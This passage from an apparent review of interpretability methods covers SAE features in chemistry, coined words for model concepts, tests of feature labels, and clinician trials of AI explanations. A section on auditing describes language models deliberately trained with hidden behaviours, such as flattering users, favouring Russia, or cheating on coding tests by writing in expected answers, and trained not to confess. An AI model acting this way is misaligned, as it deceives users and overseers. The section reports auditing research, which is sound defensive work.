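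Balaji, Chitsaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Scale Investigation of Scaling Limits in Chemical Language Models*, gave one probe all the features and another all the raw entries, so their comparison doesn't depend on finding one lucky feature. They tested both probes on ten common functional groups. The probe given the features scored higher on seven, by at most 0.04 in F1. So the SAE adds little information about these groups and mainly gathers what is already there into fewer places.

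Varadi and colleagues included better baselines for single features. For each of 31 fragments, they searched for the best detector among SAE features, principal components (the directions along which activations vary most) and random directions. The score for one molecule is

(average strength on the fragment − average strength elsewhere) / σ × √(p(1 − p))

where σ is the standard deviation of the strength and p is the fragment's share of the text. This is the ordinary correlation between a feature's strength and membership of the fragment, so a perfect detector would score 1.

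| Fragment | Best SAE feature | Best principal component | Best random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine on an aromatic ring | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Nitrile | 0.44 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Benzene | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Ketone | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Amide | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

Varadi and colleagues write that SAE features score consistently higher than the alternatives. They do for 25 of the 31 fragments. For five, including ketones and amides, a random direction did better, although the SAE had at least four times as many candidates. (Their fourth comparison, with the raw activations, gave 0.00 for every fragment. That is hard to reconcile with 0.49 for a random rotation of the same numbers.)

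Kenneth and colleagues were the most careful in selecting matches. They compared MolFormer's features with nearly 5,000 SMARTS patterns on a set of about 250,000 molecules, kept the pairs with an F1 of at least 0.5, and required them to pass again on a second set of the same size. A chance match would rarely pass both tests. They did not run the same matching on an untrained model, so some of the matches may come from the text that encodes the molecules rather than from anything MolFormer learned about them.

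Their results suggest why a term like "amide" can lack a good feature. An amide contains a carbon joined to an oxygen by a double bond and to a nitrogen by a single bond. MolFormer seems to have one feature for the carbon and oxygen and another for the carbon and nitrogen, and the first is also active on carboxylic acids. A search for an "amide feature" could therefore fail even in a model that handles amides well, because the model's features cover different parts of the molecule than the chemist's term does.

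Even a feature that closely matches a professional term may explain only a small part of a prediction. Kenneth and colleagues trained probes on MolFormer's features for 21 drug-related tasks, including predicting whether a compound causes mutations in bacteria. The three features with the most weight in the mutation task respond to nitrogen bonded to nitrogen, nitro groups and azides, which a toxicologist would recognise as warning signs. But across the tasks, deleting a probe's top three features hardly affected its performance, which fell noticeably only when 512 or more were deleted.

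### Looking for concepts nobody specified

Some of MolFormer's features have no counterpart in chemistry. Some track position in the text, and several others are active on every atom except carbon or on everything except branch markers. No SMARTS library would contain a pattern for these features, so a method that starts from chemists' terms misses them.

An SAE doesn't need the terms in advance, and Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this is what SAEs are good for. They start from two large evaluations with discouraging results. In one, covering 113 classification tasks, classifiers using SAE features did no better than classifiers using the activations directly. In the other, prompting a language model worked better than SAEs both for detecting a concept and for steering towards it. After results like these, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAEs lower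 priority.

Peng and colleagues point out that in all of those tasks, the researcher had already named the concept. There are many ways to detect something you can name, and an SAE's reconstruction always loses a little of the activation. An SAE is more useful when the researcher doesn't yet know which concept matters. Researchers have used SAEs to look for what predicts clicks on news headlines or the party of a speaker in Congress. An engineer could similarly rank the X-ray model's features by how well they predict its errors, and find the chest drain without having thought to look for it.

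The evidence is weaker than for the negative results because it consists mainly of successful examples, and Movva also led one of the main studies behind it. Ranking thousands of features by their link to an outcome can also put some at the top by chance, so the top-ranked features need to be tested on new data.

In chemistry, Cohen, Hasson and Tanovic found a feature that was strong on three compounds, all of which reportedly act on the same three opioid receptors. Two of the compounds have similar structures, but the third is rather different, and the part that all three share also occurs in 247 other molecules. The feature might therefore represent something about how the compounds act in the body. However, the researchers found it by searching all the features for the one whose molecules had the most targets in common, and two of the three compounds are so similar that coincidence is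 hard to rule out.

Peng and colleagues call a concept "unknown" if the researcher could not have specified it beforehand, even if it has a familiar name. "Surprise" would count if nobody had guessed that it predicts clicks. A concept that no profession has a word for is a harder case.

### Coining new words

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that concepts that have no term are common. Their premise is that people and machines divide up the world differently, so even a concept that seems shared will differ on inspection. They want researchers to coin new words for machine concepts that people need to learn and human concepts that machines need to learn. A good new word is specific enough to be informative, general enough to be used often, and easy to combine with the rest of the language.

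Hewitt and colleagues respond to the objection that existing words are enough because people can always combine them into a longer description. They accept that this may be possible but consider it impractical. Without the word "house", a speaker would have to describe a house every time and could not easily form the word "houseboat". They also respond to the objection that the gap between human and model concepts will close as models improve. They expect it to widen, since a system that surpasses people will have more concepts that people lack.

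To coin a word, they add a new token to a model's vocabulary and train only the list of numbers that represents it. The rest of the model is frozen, so it behaves exactly as before whenever the word is absent. The training data are prompts that contain the word, each with a preferred and a rejected response. They made three words for Gemma:

- **Length.** On the instructions they tested, Gemma never kept to a requested range such as 600 to 1,000 words. With the new word in the request, it did so much more often.
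- **Diversity.** Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing finds the right one within ten tries 69% of the time. Gemma kept answering 5 or 7, and its chance was only about 20% even after 100 tries. The new word raised it sharply.
- **Gemma's own idea of a good answer.** Gemma scored its own responses out of five, and the word's training data preferred the high-scoring ones. When a prompt asked for an "extremely good" answer in this sense, the scores averaged 3.8. For "extremely not good", they averaged 3.2.

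Only the third word is relevant to understanding a model, because the first two convey human concepts to it. The researchers learned from the third word that Gemma gives high scores to effusive answers and low scores to refusals. This is useful to know, but ordinary English can express it. The experiments are stronger evidence that a coined word can control a model than that existing vocabulary is inadequate.

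In a follow-up paper, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) asked models to describe what their new words mean. For a word trained on incorrect answers, one description began "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". The researchers tested descriptions by putting them into prompts and measuring whether they produced the same behaviour as the word. Some descriptions contained what they call machine-only synonyms, words that a person would see as unrelated but that have a similar effect on the model. A description can therefore pass the test because it works on the model, yet be uninformative or misleading to a human overseer.

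### Teaching grandmasters without a word

The best evidence that people can learn a machine's concept comes from chess. AlphaZero learned the game only by playing against itself, and became far stronger than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero for concepts that human players lack, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters who had all held world titles.

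AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring a tree of possible continuations. The researchers took positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. In each, they compared the activations z⁺ along the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with the activations z⁻ along weaker lines. They then looked for the direction v with the smallest total of absolute entries such that

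v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ at every step

The idea is that AlphaZero chooses the line because it contains more of some concept, and v is a direction for that concept. For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed. On concepts with human labels, such as which pieces are on the board, the same method often needed only about ten examples.

Most of the directions were useless, so the researchers applied two filters. The first tested whether a concept can be taught. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero, the student, on positions that exemplify the concept, then measured how often it chose AlphaZero's move in new positions of the same kind. Students improved much more with these positions than with random ones from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

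The second filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues collected AlphaZero's activations on 17,184 positions from its own games and the same number from human games. They kept a concept only if the activations from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct its direction more accurately than those from human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates. The filter is only an indirect test of what people know, because strong players may understand an idea that seldom appears in their games.

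Like the student network, the grandmasters first tried to solve positions for a concept, then studied AlphaZero's choices in examples of it, and then tried again. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often afterwards. In one example, most players would capture a pawn with the rook on the side of the board where the fight is. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to regroup on the other side.

The study compared four players' performance before and after training, so practice could explain part of the improvement. It still matters for the argument about vocabulary, because the players learned from examples without anyone coining a word. The researchers say they relied on the champions' ability to generalise in place of a new language. The players' comments also showed that they understood the plans. According to Schut and colleagues, the concepts often combine familiar chess ideas in ways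 that go against traditional principles. Such concepts seem explainable in human language, though each may take a paragraph.

Odd results are also unusually easy to check in chess, because a stronger program can confirm that an odd move is good. No comparable check exists for an odd sign on a tissue slide. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues found tumours that their model classed as HPV-positive without any of the typical signs, and they could not tell whether this was a discovery or an artefact.

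### The cost of a familiar name

If a model does have a new concept, labeling it with the nearest professional term will hide whatever is new about it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim illustrate this with the "sentiment neuron", a single unit that OpenAI researchers found in a language model in 2017. It tracked quite well whether a review was positive or negative. Once it was called "sentiment", people had little reason to ask how it differs from what they mean by the word. Hewitt and colleagues would write it as sentiment with a small M for "machine", to signal that the difference still needs investigating.

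If a pathologist had to label the slides from a list of known signs of HPV, the unexplained group would end up under the closest sign, and the record would no longer show that what the model was using was an open question. In law, the label "was reverse-engineered" on feature 20148 omits that the feature also activates when reverse engineering is only a possibility.

A coined word doesn't help an overseer who hasn't learned it. To a radiologist, "chest tube with a small M" is only slightly more informative than "feature 4,117". A workable compromise is to keep the familiar term and list with it the cases where it fails. Suppose feature 4,117 is active on 93 of 100 X-rays with a chest tube. If the seven misses all show the thin, curled type of drain, a radiologist can rename the feature "wide chest tube" in a minute. If the radiologist can't name anything the seven have in common, they are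 the images to study first.

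## Tests that could show a translation to be wrong

A radiologist can check the sentence "a chest tube is in place" by looking at the X-ray. But the X-ray doesn't show whether the model detected the tube or whether the tube raised the model's estimate, so someone has to run the model again to test those claims.

| Claim | What decides it | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| "A chest tube is in place" | Looking at the film | The radiologist |
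| "Feature 4,117 is active when a tube is visible" | Running the model on films with and without tubes | The radiologist chooses the films, and an engineer reads off the feature |
| "The estimate would be lower without the tube" | Running the model on the same film with the tube edited out | Anyone who can submit images to the model |
| "The estimate depends on feature 4,117" | Turning the feature off and letting the later layers run | Someone with access to the model's internals, usually the manufacturer or an auditor it has let in |

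A hospital that bought the model as a finished product can test the first and third claims itself. For the other two it depends on the manufacturer, which has an interest in the result. The overseer should therefore choose the cases and, before anyone runs the model, write down predictions and decide what counts as failure, since none of this requires access to the model's internals.

### Predicting what the model will do

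If a translation describes the model correctly, it should help a reader predict the model's behaviour on new cases. Researchers call this counterfactual simulatability. For the X-ray model, the engineer could give some radiologists the translation and a set of new films, each in an original and an edited version. The radiologists write down which edits will change the estimate, and only then does the engineer run the model. Other radiologists make the same predictions without the translation, because experienced people can guess a good deal. The translation fails if it doesn't improve the predictions. (A third group could receive translations shuffled between cases, a control that researchers have also used with doctors.)

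Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, ran a large test of this kind with AI agents as the readers. They started from odd behaviour in mostly real conversations. In one, the language model Gemma 3 had to explain code with parameters named "max" and "min", and it misstated the range of the code's results in 26 of 30 answers. When an AI investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30.

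Each such experiment became a claim that an edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. True claims came from edits that had changed it by 50 points or more, and false claims from edits that had changed it by 15 or less. The false claims were plausible because the investigator had thought those edits worth trying. The final set for Gemma had 1,294 claims.

The reader, Claude Opus 4.8, estimated the probability that each claim was true, first from the conversation alone and then with the addition of an activation oracle, an NLA or labelled SAE features. None of the three helped. Across all the settings tested on Gemma, the AUC changed by between −0.012 and +0.004, which is compatible with no change. The result was the same with a second model under study and with readers from two other companies.

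The tools' output nearly always mentioned both the edit's target and the behaviour, but rarely connected the two. Among claims whose edit changed the behaviour, the NLA's text explicitly described one as causing the other in only 0.6% of cases.

Karvonen and colleagues didn't let the reader steer or patch the model, because that would come close to running the experiment whose result it had to predict. Their finding is therefore not evidence against a translation that includes the result of an intervention, such as the fall of 0.47. They admit that anyone with access to the model could run the edit, but they see the test as a stand-in for questions that no edit can settle cleanly, such as whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested affected an answer.

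The Russian replies also look less impressive as a success for NLAs when compared with unaided guesses. The researchers described the behaviour to two older Claude models without giving the cause, and asked for five hypotheses. Claude Opus 4.1 put the mismatched training data first in 9 of 10 attempts, and Opus 4.5 did so in 3 of 10. The researchers knew the cause when they wrote the description, which may have helped the models a little. Still, a good guesser might have found the cause without reading any activations.

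Blind prediction can't distinguish between two explanations that predict the same thing. If nearly every film with a tube also shows air under the skin, a radiologist who believes the feature represents tubes will predict as well as one who believes it represents air under the skin.

### Cases that separate two readings

The remedy is to write cases on which the two readings disagree. Suppose an engineer gives a chemist a feature labelled "amide". Four small molecules are enough to tell some likely readings apart:

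| Molecule | SMILES | "Amide" | "Carbonyl" | "Nitrogen" | "Carbonyl and nitrogen, anywhere" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acetamide | CC(=O)N | active | active | active | active |
| Acetone | CC(=O)C | – | active | – | – |
| Ethylamine | CCN | – | – | active | – |
| Aminoacetone | CC(=O)CN | – | active | active | active |

If the feature is active on acetamide and aminoacetone but not on the other two, the label is wrong, because aminoacetone has both parts of an amide, the carbonyl group and the nitrogen, but they aren't joined. In practice the chemist would want perhaps twenty molecules of each kind, some of them in several spellings, since a single molecule could activate the feature for an unrelated reason.

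A lawyer could test feature 20148 the same way, which was the best match for both "was reverse-engineered" and "could be reverse-engineered". The lawyer would write pairs of passages that differ only in whether the defendant took the product apart or merely could have. If the feature is equally strong on both passages, the label "was reverse-engineered" fails the test. Denamganaï's lineups of true and false accounts also relied on near misses, but used them as descriptions of one conversation rather than as new inputs to the model.

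Pairs of images are harder to make. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, had an image generator change one attribute of a bird, for instance from a plain breast to a spotted one. In everyday scenes, it removed one kind of object. Software checked the edits, and people then weeded out the failures. The researchers had already matched features to attributes using ordinary annotated photographs. For the birds, their score was

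score = (change in the share of images on which the added attribute's features are active) − (the same change for the removed attribute's features)

In an invented example, the "spotted" features are active on 20% of the images before the edit and 75% after it, while the "plain" features fall from 70% to 30%. The score is 0.55 − (−0.40) = 0.95, where 2 is perfect and 0 means no consistent response.

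Features that match the annotations well can still score badly on the edited pairs. As the dictionaries of one common type of SAE grew, they matched the bird annotations better, but their score on the edited pairs peaked early and then dropped sharply. Presumably many of the matched features were responding to something that usually appears with the attribute. Klotz and colleagues did not test medical images, where it is harder to edit out a drain without changing the lung.

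Separating cases work only for readings that somebody has thought of. They also leave open whether the later layers use the feature at all.

### How many cases are enough

Suppose feature 4,117 is active on 90% of films with a chest tube (its sensitivity) and inactive on 90% of films without one (its specificity). In a test with equal numbers of both, the label "chest tube" is right for 90% of the films on which the feature is active. Now suppose that only 2% of a hospital's films show a tube. Among 10,000 films:

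| | Tube | No tube |
|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 180 | 980 |
| Feature inactive | 20 | 8,820 |

The feature is active on 1,160 films, and 180 of those have a tube. A radiologist who checked all 1,160 for a tube would find the label right on about 16% of them.

The same arithmetic applies when someone uses a label to predict where a feature is active. In Bouchacourt and Brison's search engine, for example, the average feature is active on only about 2% of texts.

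The result depends mostly on the false-positive rate, here 10%, and small tests hardly measure it. The five medical experts in Bouchacourt and Brison's evaluation made no false alarms on 15 passages where the feature was inactive. If the true rate is p, the chance of 15 correct answers in a row is (1 − p)¹⁵. This falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/15) ≈ 0.18

If a label makes no errors on fifteen negative cases, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 18%, at 95% confidence. In the hospital example, a rate of 18% would mean 1,764 false alarms, and the label would be right for only 9% of the films it flags, whereas with a rate of zero it would be right for all of them.

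An overseer would need 299 negative cases without an error to bring the upper limit below 1%. Even then, the label might be right for only 65% of the films it flags. The 30 passages in the experts' test were also spread over 30 features, so the result applies to the labels as a group and doesn't establish that any one of them is right.

Negative cases that nearly fit a label are best for showing that the label is wrong, but they overstate how often it will be wrong in ordinary use. A radiologist therefore needs both deliberately difficult films and a random sample of the hospital's own.

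### Planting a flaw

The tests so far check a translation that somebody has already chosen. An overseer also needs to know whether the whole procedure would reveal a serious fault. To test this, an engineer can train a copy of the X-ray model on films in which most pneumothorax cases have a small mark in the corner. The engineer confirms that removing the mark lowers the copy's estimate, then prepares translations in the usual way for this copy and for others without the planted flaw. A radiologist reviews the translations without knowing which copies have the flaw. The procedure fails if the radiologist doesn't name the mark, or if they report just as many faults in the copies without the flaw.

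In a similar exercise with a language model, by Marks and colleagues in 2025, three of four human teams found a hidden objective that researchers had trained into the model. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the people with an AI agent, which can repeat the exercise as often as needed. They built 56 versions of Llama 3.3, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained them not to confess.

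The agent made 16 attempts on each model with each tool. An attempt succeeded if any of up to ten final guesses was correct. With ordinary chat alone, the agent found the behaviour 35.5% of the time. With the best tool, it succeeded 58.0% of the time. That tool has a second model write many varied openings for the model under study to continue, and it reads no activations. Steering the model towards honesty lowered the rate to 22.3%, partly because the steered models produced false confessions that the agent then pursued.

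SAE labels gave little benefit overall, though they helped in one case. The agent uncovered a model's hidden scepticism towards AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts without the labels, 8 of 16 with them, and 14 of 16 with an activation oracle. In another case, the agent didn't follow up on relevant labels. The model cheated on programming problems by writing in the expected test answers, and one feature was labelled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. A programmer might have known what to try next, but the experiment had no human experts for comparison.

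The success rate also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged over the tools, it was 51.3% for the easiest type of model and 22.2% for the hardest, so one planted flaw is a poor basis for judging a method. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones. Karvonen and colleagues point out that narrow extra training often leaves traces in the activations that are unrelated to the prompt, and a reader can look for whatever seems out of place. A natural fault such as reliance on the drain involves something that is expected to be there, so it may not stand out in the same way.

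All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't show how often the agent would wrongly report one in a model that had none, which an overseer would also need to know. A method that finds a mark in the corner of a film may still miss a slight difference in brightness across the whole film.

### The same procedure on a random network

In a neuroscience study, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. Standard analyses found brain regions that predicted social emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same weakness, because several of its methods give plausible explanations of networks that have learned nothing. The paper recommends testing every finding against explicit alternatives.

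In one test, the engineer repeats the entire procedure, including the dictionary, the labels and the scores, on a network with random weights. If the labels for the random network score about as well as those for the trained model, the scores are not evidence that the labels describe anything the model has learned. Adebayo and colleagues earlier used this check on heat maps.

Automated label scores can fail to distinguish a trained model from a random one. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the Pythia language models and on copies with random weights. A language model labelled 100 features from each SAE, then used the labels to judge whether the words marked in a text were the ones that activate the feature. For the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the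 AUCs for the trained and random versions overlapped. The gap was wider for small models.

The scores fell almost to chance when the researchers fed the trained model random noise in place of words, so they do reflect something, though it may be mostly the text. Even a random network turns the same word into similar activations each time, so an SAE can find a feature for the word "tube", and a labeller can label it correctly. In the random networks, features tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens at every depth, while in the trained ones they became less tied to single tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score can't show that SAEs find anything in trained models, but they don't claim that SAEs find nothing. An overseer could ask to see the random network's labels next to the trained model's. If both lists consist of single words, the labels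 aren't evidence of medical knowledge.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model but made the dictionary partly random. A judge used each label to sort 50 texts that activated the feature from 50 that didn't. Accuracy was about 0.90 for ordinary dictionaries and 0.87 to 0.88 for the closest partly random control. The two also scored nearly the same (0.72 and 0.73) on a test of editing facts, such as making the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language people speak there.

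That control was only partly random, because training could move each direction as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or more (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). A direction at that limit can have a similarity of 0.6 to the one training moves it toward, while two random directions in the 2,304-dimensional space used here typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The control could therefore learn a great deal. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. The label scores are still a warning, since severely restricting what the dictionary could learn lowered them by only two or three points.

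In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) scored the labels of one SAE five times with different random seeds. The scores averaged 0.839 with a standard deviation of only 0.004, so they are quite repeatable, and noise alone doesn't explain the problem. Chanin also checked some other measures of SAE quality on artificial data whose true features are known, but couldn't check label scores this way because artificial features have no meaning for a label to express.

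The nearest medical evidence is Wu, Wu and Sun's intruder test, in which a random encoder scored close to the trained ones. Separating cases seem to distinguish trained from random models better. In Klotz and colleagues' experiments, the score on edited pairs dropped almost to zero when the dictionary was untrained. One common measure of whether features have a single meaning barely changed, and a measure of how well the dictionary preserves similarities between images was higher without training. But a random control tests a procedure, and a sound procedure can still produce wrong labels. Even if the X-ray model's labels far outscored a random network's, "chest tube" could be the wrong name for feature 4,117.

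## Whether explanations in experts' terms help them catch model errors

An expert who receives an accurate explanation in their own terms may still accept a wrong answer from the model. Researchers have studied this in medicine by having clinicians diagnose cases with and without explanations. The results may not apply to chemists, who can often settle a doubtful prediction with a measurement, or to lawyers, who can read the whole document.

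### Following good advice and bad advice

Judging whether an explanation helps requires measuring separately how often experts follow the model when it is right and how often they follow it when it is wrong. Following it when it is wrong is called over-reliance. Overall accuracy combines the two rates, so it can improve even if one of them gets worse.

Suppose a model gives one of two answers for each of 100 X-rays and is right on 80. With only two answers, a radiologist who rejects a wrong one gives the right one. These numbers are invented:

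| | Follows correct answers | Follows wrong answers | Wrong answers caught | Right diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 90% | 60% | 8 of 20 | 80 |
| Answer with explanation | 95% | 75% | 5 of 20 | 81 |

Researchers who reported only the last column would count this explanation as a small success. If the model were right on only 50 of the X-rays, the same two changes would lower the number of correct diagnoses from 65 to 60. So a trial's result also depends on how many of the model's wrong answers the researchers include.

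Trust and confidence also differ from the ability to catch errors, since a doctor who becomes more confident in every diagnosis, right or wrong, is no better at telling which ones are wrong.

### Heat maps beside the answer

In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues published a randomised trial in which 457 hospital clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. Without AI, they got 73.0% of the diagnoses right. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered this by 11.3 percentage points. When the predictions came with a heat map on the chest X-ray, the drop was 9.1 points, which was not significantly different. The researchers had computed the maps from the model's internals, so clinicians had a chance to see that something was wrong with the model, but few seem to have benefited.

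*Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (Sümer, Huber and colleagues, 2025) reports the effects of right and wrong predictions separately. The researchers asked 31 medical geneticists to recognise five genetic syndromes from photographs of children's faces. Each geneticist diagnosed a photograph unaided, then saw the model's probabilities and answered again. Thirteen of them also saw a heat map and a score for the eyes, nose and mouth, both computed from the network's layers. The researchers chose the photographs so that about a third of the predictions were wrong. The confidence scale ran from −2 to +2.

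| Model's prediction | Accuracy, probabilities only | Accuracy, with maps | Confidence, probabilities only | Confidence, with maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | +19.0 points | +14.6 points | +0.30 | +0.41 |
| Wrong | −21.3 points | −20.5 points | −0.06 | −0.15 |

Wrong predictions led both groups to make about one fewer correct diagnosis in every five photographs. The maps seemed to make the geneticists appropriately less confident when the model was wrong, but didn't stop them from switching to the wrong syndrome. With 31 participants, the differences in confidence could be due to chance.

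Two trials described by Ud Din and colleagues point the same way. Jin and colleagues had 35 neurosurgeons grade brain tumours from MRI scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the model's prediction and 88.5% with a heat map added, and that last step was not significant. When the heat map led a surgeon to change a decision, the change was wrong 31% of the time. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues collected 2,760 decisions on mammograms from 92 radiologists. Neither heat maps nor heat maps with numerical descriptions reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions. (The researchers had designed those explanations by hand, so the trial tested the format and not any model's internals.)

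Studies of prostate MRI allow a rough comparison between heat maps and explanations in medical terms. Gulum and colleagues showed ten radiologists several kinds of attribution map, and the radiologists rated all of them poorly, mainly because the maps marked the wrong places. A companion study found that such maps did not help radiologists detect lesions. Hamm and colleagues gave seven radiologists interactive explanations built from clinical concepts. They report better understanding, more trust and more accurate scores on PI-RADS, the standard scale for suspicious prostate lesions. Ud Din and colleagues conclude that the type of explanation matters at least as much as whether one is given. That may well be right, but the studies also differed in design, and seven radiologists is a very small sample.

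### Skin cancer in dermatologists' own terms

The best-known attempt to explain a model in a profession's vocabulary concerns melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer that can look like a harmless mole. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024), 14 dermatologists marked 3,611 images with terms from a fixed list, such as "grey patterns", which counts towards melanoma, and "only one pattern and only one colour", which counts towards a mole. A network learned to detect each term, and the system diagnosed melanoma if the network found at least two melanoma terms. The detected terms therefore determined the diagnosis, as in a concept bottleneck. The screen also outlined the area of the image that most influenced the detection of each term.

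In three rounds, the trial measured 116 clinicians' balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of melanomas and the share of moles they classified correctly. It was 66.2% without AI, 72.3% with the system's diagnosis and 73.2% with the diagnosis and explanation. The 0.9-point gain from adding the explanation was not statistically significant. Compared with the diagnosis-only round, the clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses rose by about 12% and their trust in the system by about 18%.

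They also agreed with the system slightly more often, 79.5% of the time compared with 77.1%. When the system was wrong, agreement rose from 63% to 67.9%. The average change of 4.8 points was not significant (confidence interval −1.2 to 10.9 points). The trial therefore can't rule out a sizeable increase in over-reliance, but it practically rules out a useful decrease.

Trust was slightly higher when the system's terms matched the ones a clinician had chosen unaided in the first round (correlation 0.09), as one would expect if people trust explanations that sound like their own. Such a match is an unreliable basis for trust, because dermatologists often disagree about the terms. On a scale from 0 to 1, the terms two clinicians used for the same image overlapped by 0.28 on average, about the same as a clinician's and the system's (0.27).

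*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) reports a better result with a revised system. Seventy-six dermatologists diagnosed 16 images each, first with the system's diagnosis and later with explanations added. Their balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, or about one more correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

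The researchers suggest three reasons for the difference from 2024. The new classifier was more accurate (86.5% against 81%). Participants only had to make a diagnosis, without rating their trust and confidence. And the screen showed only the explanation the system was most confident about, whereas the earlier version listed every term it detected, including doubtful ones.

Everyone saw the images with explanations second, and no group saw them twice without explanations, so some of the gain may come from seeing the images again. The researchers reply that physicians remember medical images poorly, which makes recall of particular images unlikely but doesn't rule out improvement through practice. The overall figure also doesn't show whether the dermatologists caught more of the system's errors. In the cases used for eye tracking, disagreement with the system fell from 109 of 753 to 95, so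 some of the gain may come from following a fairly accurate system more often.

The revised system also seems to have weakened the link between explanation and diagnosis. To train it on images without expert annotations, the researchers gave the network separate outputs for the diagnosis and the terms. The diagnosis no longer follows from the terms by a fixed rule, so a term on the screen might play little part in it, and a dermatologist would have no way of noticing. This version improved accuracy, but there is less reason to think its explanations are faithful.

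### Doctors who could edit the terms

If the terms determine the answer, a doctor can change one and see whether the answer changes. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) let 12 doctors with expertise in dermatology do this. Their concept bottleneck model used 22 terms, such as "plaque" and "scale", to classify lesions as malignant or not. Each term had a slider, and moving it immediately updated the model's diagnosis.

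The doctors diagnosed ten images each, and the model was right on seven. Seven of the doctors used the sliders, making 93 changes. The researchers classed 48 of these as corrections of a term the model had got wrong. The other 45 looked more like exploration, such as moving a slider partway or several times. Only 14 of the 93 changes altered the diagnosis.

If a doctor sets "plaque" to zero and the diagnosis stays the same, the doctor learns that the model gives that term little weight in this case. But doctors had to try several changes to learn how the model works, and five tried none. The doctors also didn't know the right answer in advance, unlike the engineers who moved a feature slider until the model gave the right answer.

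In both this study and a larger one with lay people playing blackjack, explanations in terms of concepts brought people's answers closer to the model's without significantly improving accuracy. The researchers add that the trust people gained by moving the sliders was sometimes misplaced. The explanations were part of the model's own computation, so a lack of faithfulness probably isn't the main reason for the disappointing result. A more likely reason is that the model combined the terms differently from the doctors, since someone can agree with every term without knowing whether the model weighed them sensibly.

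### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

Language models can supply an explanation in fluent medical prose, without anyone examining their activations. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested this kind of text with 101 American radiologists and GPT-4, by now an old model. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 published cases from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. The researchers assigned them at random to one of four groups:

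- no AI;
- a single diagnosis, with little or no explanation;
- a list of five possible diagnoses, each with a brief justification;
- one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

Radiologists who saw an AI's step-by-step reasoning were right more often than those who worked without AI, by 12.2 percentage points. They also did better than those who saw a single diagnosis from the AI (by 7.2 points) and those who saw a list of diagnoses (by 9.7 points). Neither the single diagnosis nor the list significantly improved accuracy compared with working without AI.

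The comparison is not quite fair to the other formats, because asking GPT-4 for its reasoning also improved its answers. It was right on 80% of the cases with step-by-step reasoning, 75% with a single diagnosis and 65% with a list, counting only the first item. Spitzer and colleagues tried to account for this in two ways. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning remained in a statistical model that adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, but it was no longer significant when they kept only the cases where all the formats were right or all were wrong. They point out that the second analysis discards the cases where the format could matter most. It also leaves fewer cases, so it may have missed a real effect.

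The researchers also report how often the radiologists' diagnosis matched GPT-4's:

| GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation | Single diagnosis | List of five | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Diagnosis right, explanation wrong | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Diagnosis wrong, explanation right | 25.0% | 63.3% | no such cases |
| Both wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

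Spitzer and colleagues conclude that visible reasoning helps radiologists judge when to follow the advice. The comparison with the list seems to support this. But radiologists who saw the reasoning followed about 30% of the wrong answers, as did those who saw a single diagnosis (bottom row). The reasoning may have helped radiologists accept correct answers, but there is no sign that it helped them catch wrong ones.

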